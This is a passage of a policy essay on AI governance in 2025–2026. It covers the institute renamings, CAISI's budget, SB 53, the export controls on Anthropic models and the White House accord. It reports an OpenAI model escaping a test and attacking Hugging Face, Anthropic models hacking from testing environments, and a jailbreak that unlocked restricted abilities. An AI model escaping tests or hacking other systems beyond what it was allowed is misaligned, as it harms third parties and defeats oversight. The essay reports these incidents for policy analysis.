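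National security is only partly a co-benefit of AI safety work. Catching fraudsters and staying ahead of China have value even if AI never causes a catastrophe, but stopping a terrorist from using AI to make a biological weapon directly reduces catastrophic risk. The security argument therefore gives governments extra reasons to fund safety work, while drawing their attention to some catastrophes more than others.

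### Britain's institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would also assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but Kyle announced no new budget.

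The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Kyle's department said it was dealing with bias through other programmes.

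The announcement did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the government must not ignore them. A written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025) called the institute "critical to this mission". Britain therefore kept loss of control within the institute's remit, though it gave the subject much less publicity than crime and weapons.

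### The American centre

The US institute was in a weaker position. According to Evotek's *Trump Admin Rebrands AI Safety Institute, Drops ‘Safety’ Focus*, its first director left in February 2025 and its staff did not attend the Paris summit. Kraus explains that some Republicans saw "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship".

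On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he also gave the centre a large national security role.

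CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and would test companies' models under voluntary agreements. The US Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also check rival countries' models for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that someone can exploit later) and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

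The list did not include loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also makes that risk harder to add, because researchers may not be able to show that a future model would escape human control until someone has built it.

CAISI received little extra money at first under its new name. Its basic budget for the 2026 financial year was $10 million, the same as in the previous two years, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, also counts half of a two-year $10 million loan, which brings the total to about $15 million. It estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks, or $26 million for a minimal version. The US would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government's total budget.

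### What the AI Action Plan endorsed

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025, was mostly about removing regulation and building data centres. But it also endorsed three kinds of research that safety advocates had wanted for years: interpretability, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers; AI control, which looks for ways to keep a system within limits people set; and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail.

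The administration justified this research by its military value. Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes its behaviour hard to predict, and so hard to rely on in defence or other work where lives are at stake. According to the plan, breakthroughs would let the US use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. The plan recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

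A general can accept the national security argument without believing that AI might escape human control. But the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) defined the control research as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control", so the same programme could serve national security and also help prevent a loss of control.

The military justification has two weaknesses. First, an army wants to predict how the systems it uses now will behave, and that may not require research into whether much more capable models would deceive their developers. Second, if safety research succeeds, the army will probably give AI more to do, which could offset some of the gain in safety.

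The plan also addressed more familiar threats by having CAISI lead tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The administration expected the dangers in American models to appear soon in those of rival countries. It also wanted federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It planned to enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises, which goes further than a measure everyone would adopt anyway.

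IFP points out that the plan's recommendations are not legally binding. Its budget estimates also suggest that, if money were short, CAISI would first drop its help with DARPA's research on interpretability and control. The minimal, $26 million version of CAISI could run basic tests for weapons, cyberattacks and backdoors, but could not spare people for this research. DARPA could still do the research alone, but CAISI would not be contributing to the part of the plan most relevant to loss of control.

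### The case for the security argument

CAISI survived, which was far from certain in early 2025. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Vance, in Paris, had dismissed the subject of safety. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

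The centre then gained support within the administration. In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) describe a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, even though the administration wanted to cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. According to IFP, officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, so it was not a reaction to that model's hacking abilities.

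The reasons given in the request differ greatly from those given in 2023. NIST wanted the money to speed up AI innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance", as well as to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats. When members of Congress asked for more funding in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), they similarly called NIST's work on AI testing, security and interpretability critical to maintaining the country's "edge".

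Presenting their work as national security also gave the institutes more powerful partners. Britain's institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the Defence Ministry. CAISI works with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, which have classified information about weapons that a civilian office would struggle to get, and far more money. IFP calculates that the $84 million for a fully equipped CAISI is less than the Pentagon spends in an hour.

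The security argument probably helped, but the institute had other things in its favour, so it is hard to tell how much of this the new name achieved. The House science committee had already approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre. MacKenzie credits support from industry, the public and lawmakers of both parties. Leicht, who by 2026 was describing CAISI's return from an apparent "deathbed", thinks governments eventually come back to an agency that is good at its job.

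It had not prepared the government for Mythos either. According to IFP, the White House hastily formed a task force after the model's release in April 2026, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to the model.

### Objections to the new name

Three days after Kyle's announcement, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that politicians would see through a change of vocabulary. They would easily recognise an advocate who used to warn Congress about open models and loss of control as "safety" issues and was now making the same requests in the name of "security". Leicht thought a new name could help only if it reflected a real change in what advocates were asking for, and saw little discussion of what they were prepared to give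 up.

Leicht thought that both parties might quietly support a cheap safety policy, but that an expensive one would give somebody a reason to start a public fight. If so, calling a measure "security" makes it easier to pass only if it costs little, and measures that fail a no-regrets test remain as hard to pass as before.

Both governments in effect changed the institutes' work along with their names. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work and added crime. The US added Chinese models and foreign regulation, and stopped mentioning loss of control. This supports Leicht's view that political agreement requires concessions. These concessions were acceptable to people who mainly feared weapons and hackers, but less so to anyone who had wanted the institutes to study bias or prepare for a loss of control.

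A month later, Leicht objected more broadly in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. "Securitisation" means moving decisions about a technology from companies and civilian officials to the national security agencies. Leicht thought this was a choice, though many people in AI policy treated it as inevitable, and that confident predictions of securitisation could help bring it about. Some of those predicting it had something to gain, including AI companies that wanted protection from new competitors and safety advocates who wanted Republicans to listen.

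Leicht worried that secrecy would shut out independent experts and voters and be very hard to reverse. Military competition could also make countries less careful about safety. On this view, advocates who won an argument by invoking security might later be excluded from the decisions.

By summer 2026 Leicht expected securitisation to happen anyway, because the dangers were real and governments were powerful enough to take control. Leicht now advised limiting the damage by keeping civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, passing a law soon and giving independent testers a formal role. The forecast had changed more than the objection, since a government can be right about a threat and still give its intelligence agencies too much power over the response.

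The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected for a different reason (Khlaaf, 2025, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*). Its chief AI scientist welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate the risks of using AI in defence. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready.

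In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) developed the argument by comparing AI with nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. Safety engineers start with a level of risk that society has agreed to accept, then collect evidence that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays below it. Under one widely used scale, a protective system in the strictest class may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, while one in the least strict class may fail up to once in ten.

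AI developers and government institutes mostly test what a model can do in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that these tests cannot show that a model is fit to help select military targets, any more than a general test of vehicles could certify a particular aircraft. They feared that talk of an arms race with China would lead governments to accept such tests in place of the usual military standards. AI companies would then decide how much risk soldiers and civilians should bear.

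One reply is that the tests have different purposes. An institute that checks whether a model could help a terrorist is not certifying it for military use, and a government can demand both kinds of evidence. Another is that engineers can use records of past failures to estimate how often a valve will fail, but no such records exist for an engineered pandemic. Khlaaf and Myers West were also sceptical of many claims about what AI could do. Their scepticism about cyberattacks now looks mistaken, but the dispute over Fable soon supported their point about missing standards.

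### The export controls on Fable

*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes a private letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026, soon after Fable 5's public release. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

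Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government imposed the control because a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have barred some of the company's safety staff from working on the models.

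The department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Fable returned on 1 July. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. According to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the company also agreed to report malicious use, and a source said it had introduced another safeguard against jailbreaks. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

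The measure deprived a leading developer of its best products for almost three weeks. No minister could have justified that by pointing to better software purchasing or more reliable chatbots. Leicht's early pessimism about expensive policies therefore needs qualifying, because officials were willing to impose a large cost on an American company once they could see a threat. However, they acted without asking Congress, and Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export law allows the government to control access to a model this way.

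The safety gain was probably smaller than customers' loss of access suggests. If Anthropic was right that other public models had similar weaknesses, an attacker could have used one of those instead. The additional safeguard was useful, but the department might have obtained it by giving Anthropic a deadline while customers kept their access.

The episode also supports AI Now's complaint. Gold observed that it exposed the lack of a consistent framework for regulating AI. There was no agreed standard for how hard a model should be to jailbreak, so the company and the department had to negotiate one under pressure. Reporters learned some of the terms from a letter, so outsiders had little chance to judge whether the terms were strict enough.

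OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved, but said that this should not become "the long-term default". The president had also signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government early. Leicht reports that the National Security Agency would help define which models the scheme covers, that officials planned to classify those decisions, and that the government would have four weeks to examine a model. Although the scheme is voluntary, a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product may not feel free to refuse.

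### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon invoked national security against one of Anthropic's safety policies. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security.

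Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August, a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That ruling concerned a parallel designation under a different law. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

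The Pentagon has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or limit a system during a war. But developers need influence over their models to train them to refuse dangerous requests and to correct bad behaviour. If the government treats this influence as a threat, it could discourage the safeguards that its own Commerce Department demanded for Fable. Other companies that want military contracts may also decide that restrictions on weapons or surveillance are too expensive, whatever their staff think of the risk.

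### Where loss of control went

The documents from the two renamings and the later American budget request show which threats became easier to discuss.

| Risk | British documents, February 2025 | US renaming, June 2025 | US budget request, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Weaknesses in foreign models | Tests of models from any source | Named | Named, for Chinese models |
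| Loss of control | Named in Kyle's letter | Not named | Not named |

Preventing AI theft also fits easily into a security agenda. The House science committee notes that the AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres, to protect sensitive government AI work from foreign states. IFP lists protecting American AI companies' intellectual property among CAISI's tasks, though it thinks the minimal version of the centre could not actively do this.

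Cyberattacks, weapons and theft are natural work for a security agency because they involve an enemy, but loss of control of an AI system may involve only a developer's mistake. To prevent it, the official most responsible might have to restrict an American company that has broken no law and is ahead of its Chinese rivals. That restriction would be hard to present as a way to beat China.

National security and AI safety researchers have more in common in their methods than in their politics. To find backdoors in Chinese models, CAISI needs ways to detect behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, and researchers could use some of the same methods on an American model that had learned to deceive its developer. IFP calls such tests an open research problem, so progress would help both groups. But the Commerce Department asked CAISI to look for this behaviour in adversaries' systems,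 and CAISI will probably start there because it has little money.

Incidents in 2026 revived the subject. Leicht describes how an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. Anthropic's models also launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's testing environments. Officials could treat these incidents as cybersecurity failures, although the attackers were the models. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, took on the investigation into what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

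A model that hacks another company is easy to recognise as a security threat. Security agencies have less reason to look for a model that quietly gives its developer misleading results in safety research, because this involves no attack or theft.

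## Low-cost and high-cost rules: California's two bills and the White House accord

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls, when this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a much stricter bill on the same dangers from the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

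Supporters of the lower-cost law hoped it would produce evidence for stronger laws. So far, other states have copied it, while the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises, including an accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

### What each bill required

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and costing more than $100 million in computing power. Before training one, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and make sure it could be shut down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example through a cyberattack. A new state board would have overseen these rules.

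SB 53 leaves most of these decisions to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

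| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published risk summary |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | $1 million |

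The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described most of these SB 1047 provisions in June 2024, when audits were due to start in 2028. A later text from the California Legislature moved the audits' start to 2026. Under the penalties described in June, a developer that had spent $200 million on a model, excluding labour, could have paid up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

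Michigan Public (2024) reported that SB 1047 would also have made companies legally liable for harm their models caused. SB 53 creates no new liability of this kind, according to a press release on the California State Senate's website.

### What the rules would cost

Supporters said both bills would cost developers little because they required little beyond what companies were already doing or had committed to do. Wiener said that SB 1047 asked large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing", as CIO Dive reported. A year later Encode (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored both bills, joined others in telling legislators that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This argument answers complaints about cost well, but it also implies that the bills would change little about what companies do, unless they stop companies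 from doing less later.

SB 53 only partly binds developers to their safety frameworks. A developer may not ignore its framework or make misleading claims about following it, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have met that condition in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

The official estimates cover the state's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected an earlier version of SB 53 to cost the state's Justice Department about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to supervise frontier AI companies more closely would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, funded mostly by fees, assessments and penalties.

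The best available estimate of the cost to developers comes from *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024), which put a high-quality set of safety tests before release at around $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini. Wilson called the calculation "back-of-the-napkin" and worked for the Center for AI Policy, which wanted mandatory testing. Even if the tests cost ten times as much, they would still cost little compared with training.

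The larger cost comes when a model fails the tests. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day. Holding it back for a month would cost the developer $150 million in revenue, more than 600 times Wilson's estimate for the tests. SB 1047 could have imposed that cost through the provision most likely to keep a dangerous model off the market. SB 53 instead lets the developer describe the risk and release the model anyway.

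### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. Legislators passed it by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if a smaller, specialised model was just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wrote that any Californian rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

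Newsom's objection about size can't explain why he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. His other objections explain his decision better. SB 53 sets no safety standards of its own, and by 2025 Newsom had advice from experts he had convened after the veto. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based the new bill on it.

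Legislators then reduced the bill's burden on companies further "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis of the near-final text by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and let companies withhold risk assessments of their internal models from the public. Anthropic supported the resulting bill. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce still wanted changes, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest concessions.

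Federal policy had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had cited the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. By the time he signed SB 53, the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name, so California had less reason to wait for federal rules. The lower cost probably helped SB 53, but so many other things had changed that it is impossible to say how much.

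### Transparency first

The main argument for starting with transparency is that legislators did not yet know enough to write good safety standards. Amodei made this case in his June 2026 essay, where he also called for a law on the security of model weights. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the dangers of AI would appear or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. If developers had to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower and better laws.

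This argument is reasonable for methods of testing, but less so for which risks to test for. SB 1047 already covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that a model commits on its own. Amodei's list in 2026 included cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and its only clear addition was automated AI research that could make the other risks grow faster.

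The AI newsletter Transformer criticized the plan as too slow. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had estimated that "powerful AI" and its dangers were one or two years away, but still recommended starting with transparency. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out that California had taken almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass a light transparency law. If Amodei's estimate was right, legislators would have to pass much tougher rules in a fraction of that time.

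Transformer also complained that he sometimes defended transparency as wise because so much was uncertain, and sometimes as all that politicians would accept. Someone who believes the first should wait for the evidence before campaigning for more than transparency, while someone who believes the second should already be doing so.

Five months later, in his June essay, Amodei called for more, saying it was time for binding regulation like that for aircraft. An independent organisation would have to test every model above a certain size for the four risks on his list, and the government could block or reverse a release if the danger was unacceptable. He also wanted safeguards against arbitrary or politically biased decisions. Such decisions are a real danger because officials could use security as a pretext to block a model they disliked for ideological reasons, as a critic of the federal government's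 testing plans explained in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

Amodei's proposal is at least as strict as SB 1047 on releases, because officials could block a release based on an outsider's test results, while SB 1047 relied first on the developer's own assessment. Less than two years after Newsom's veto, the head of a leading developer was therefore asking for the kind of rule that industry groups had fought. This supports the view that companies and governments can move from light rules to burdensome ones, but the transparency laws contributed little to this shift. Amodei's main evidence was that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws, an ability that Anthropic had discovered and announced itself.

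California's first official evidence, an annual summary of incident reports, is not due until 1 January 2027, and it may leave out many incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights. The near-final version required a report only if someone died or was injured, and it applied the same condition to a loss of control.

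The OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face probably did not meet that condition. SB 1047 might have covered the incident, because its definition included cases where a model acted without a user's request and clearly raised the risk of serious harm. Near misses like this are some of the most useful evidence for writing better rules, since they show what can go wrong before anyone is hurt.

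Developers did disclose several such incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic had described four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also revealed incidents during testing. These disclosures helped bring about the next set of promises.

### The White House accord

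On 29 September 2026, exactly two years after Newsom's veto, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

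The idea for the accord came from one of the companies. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, discussed concerns about AI regulation at a state dinner, and Zuckerberg later sent other executives a draft. It's not surprising that companies could accept a text that began with one of them.

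Each company promised four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved.

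The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies understood they had to police themselves. Earlier that day, he had promised not to limit AI development, despite calls from some researchers and executives to slow it down. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, one critic argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. What the accord adds therefore depends mostly on the auditors and the board committees.

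Part of the public case for the accord is a co-benefit, greater trust in AI. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes each company responsible for developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg said the measures should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. In 2024, Wilson had made a similar argument for mandatory tests, pointing out that people fly and buy food partly because they expect someone to have checked that both are safe.

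The comparison with aviation supports Wilson's proposal better than it supports the accord. Passengers don't have to compare airlines' safety audits, because a regulator sets a minimum standard for all airlines. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, a customer who hears that two developers passed an audit can't tell whether the audits were equally demanding, so a company could gain much of the commercial benefit by hiring a lenient auditor.

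The signatories took about nine weeks to agree on dates. On 3 December 2026 they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. Each company promised to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the pledges are still voluntary and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

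California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 partly to satisfy the bill's opponents, even though companies would have had until 2030 to prepare. A year later, Google, Meta and the others promised to hire auditors within months. They probably did so partly because the hacking incidents had made the danger easier to see, and partly because a voluntary audit is cheaper, since a company can choose the auditor and faces no fine if it misses the deadline.

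### What followed the cheap rules

Other states have taken up SB 53's approach. In December 2025, when New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was about to become law, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described it as effectively the same regulation as California's. Amodei also counts Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Such laws are easy to copy because a developer that already publishes a framework for California has little extra work to do in New York. For the same reason, each copy adds less safety than the first law did, though if one state stops enforcing its law, the others can still enforce theirs.

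The federal government has not yet turned transparency into binding standards. Its main step before the accord was the voluntary testing scheme that Trump created in June 2026. Officials made the scheme less demanding before he signed the order, cutting the government's maximum time to examine a new model from 90 days to 30, while companies had pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the order. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

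The order explicitly rules out reading its testing scheme as permission for a compulsory licence or approval system, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Officials may still learn how to test models well, which would help if Congress later made the tests compulsory. But under the current scheme, a company that objects to the results can still release its model.

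The dispute over state laws is the strongest evidence against the step-by-step approach. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reported that the order also set conditions on some federal broadband money and asked officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national law that would override the states. The order made exceptions for areas such as child safety, but not for catastrophic risk. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, responded with a bill to block it.

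The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte suggested a compromise in which states could regulate how people use AI while the federal government regulated how companies develop it. States would then probably lose the power to pass laws like SB 53 and RAISE, which regulate developers. SB 53 divides power in a similar way within California, by overriding any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

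A single national standard would be simpler for developers, and it could be a strong one, as Amodei's proposal would be if Congress adopted it. But a national law that required only transparency, and barred states from requiring more, would turn a first step into a limit. Legislators in California could read every company's safety framework but do nothing about a weakness they found there. The Bush administration used no-regrets climate measures as a limit in much the same way after 1989.

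## Slowing frontier AI development in 2026

A slowdown is much harder to justify by its other benefits than better security or stronger filters are, because it delays the product. Security and filters make a model more expensive, but the developer can still sell it. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei had long argued that caution would help a company succeed, but he defended the slowdown mainly by citing the danger of going faster.

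### The race to the top

Amodei calls his older argument the "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice and gains recruits, customers or favourable press coverage. Its rivals see what they are losing and adopt the practice too. The first company's gains help cover the cost, and the practice spreads without a law. In the second of his two essays on slowing down, Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also expects benefits that don't depend on profit, since other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry.

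Amodei's evidence comes mostly from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of some responsible practice at the company. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

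This is believable, because good AI researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or say how many candidates mentioned them. A better-documented example is his September 2026 promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within days, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* But the copying may have been incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee can see, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying.

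Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is running two races at once. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, so the race-to-the-top argument gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front, but staying in front also makes everyone else build powerful AI faster. Amodei admits this tension and says the race to the top still works, though less well, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason not to lead, since Anthropic could set an example from second place.

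He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If the industry's best practices would not prevent a catastrophe, getting every company to adopt them is too small a benefit to justify speeding up the whole field. Christiano faced the same objection over human-feedback training.

Mowshowitz is less worried about the hiring evidence, though he sees how it could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, and other companies that hear this praise may overestimate how much recruits care about them. The mistake would usually do some good, but it might not last if a company later found that it lost nobody after dropping the practice.

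Anthropic was less confident about the rewards when it wrote to investors. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but called the returns on its safety investments unclear. Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, though it has said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. Both statements to investors could be true if customers value safety but nobody can yet measure how much. Even so, an uncertain reward is a weak reason to delay the models that bring in most of the company's revenue.

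### Why Amodei changed his mind

For most of 2026, Anthropic would not slow down alone. In January, Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, which Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read as reaffirming that Anthropic would keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June, the company proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, this condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon.

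*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps even more with the next model. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Earlier in September, OpenAI had said that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026).

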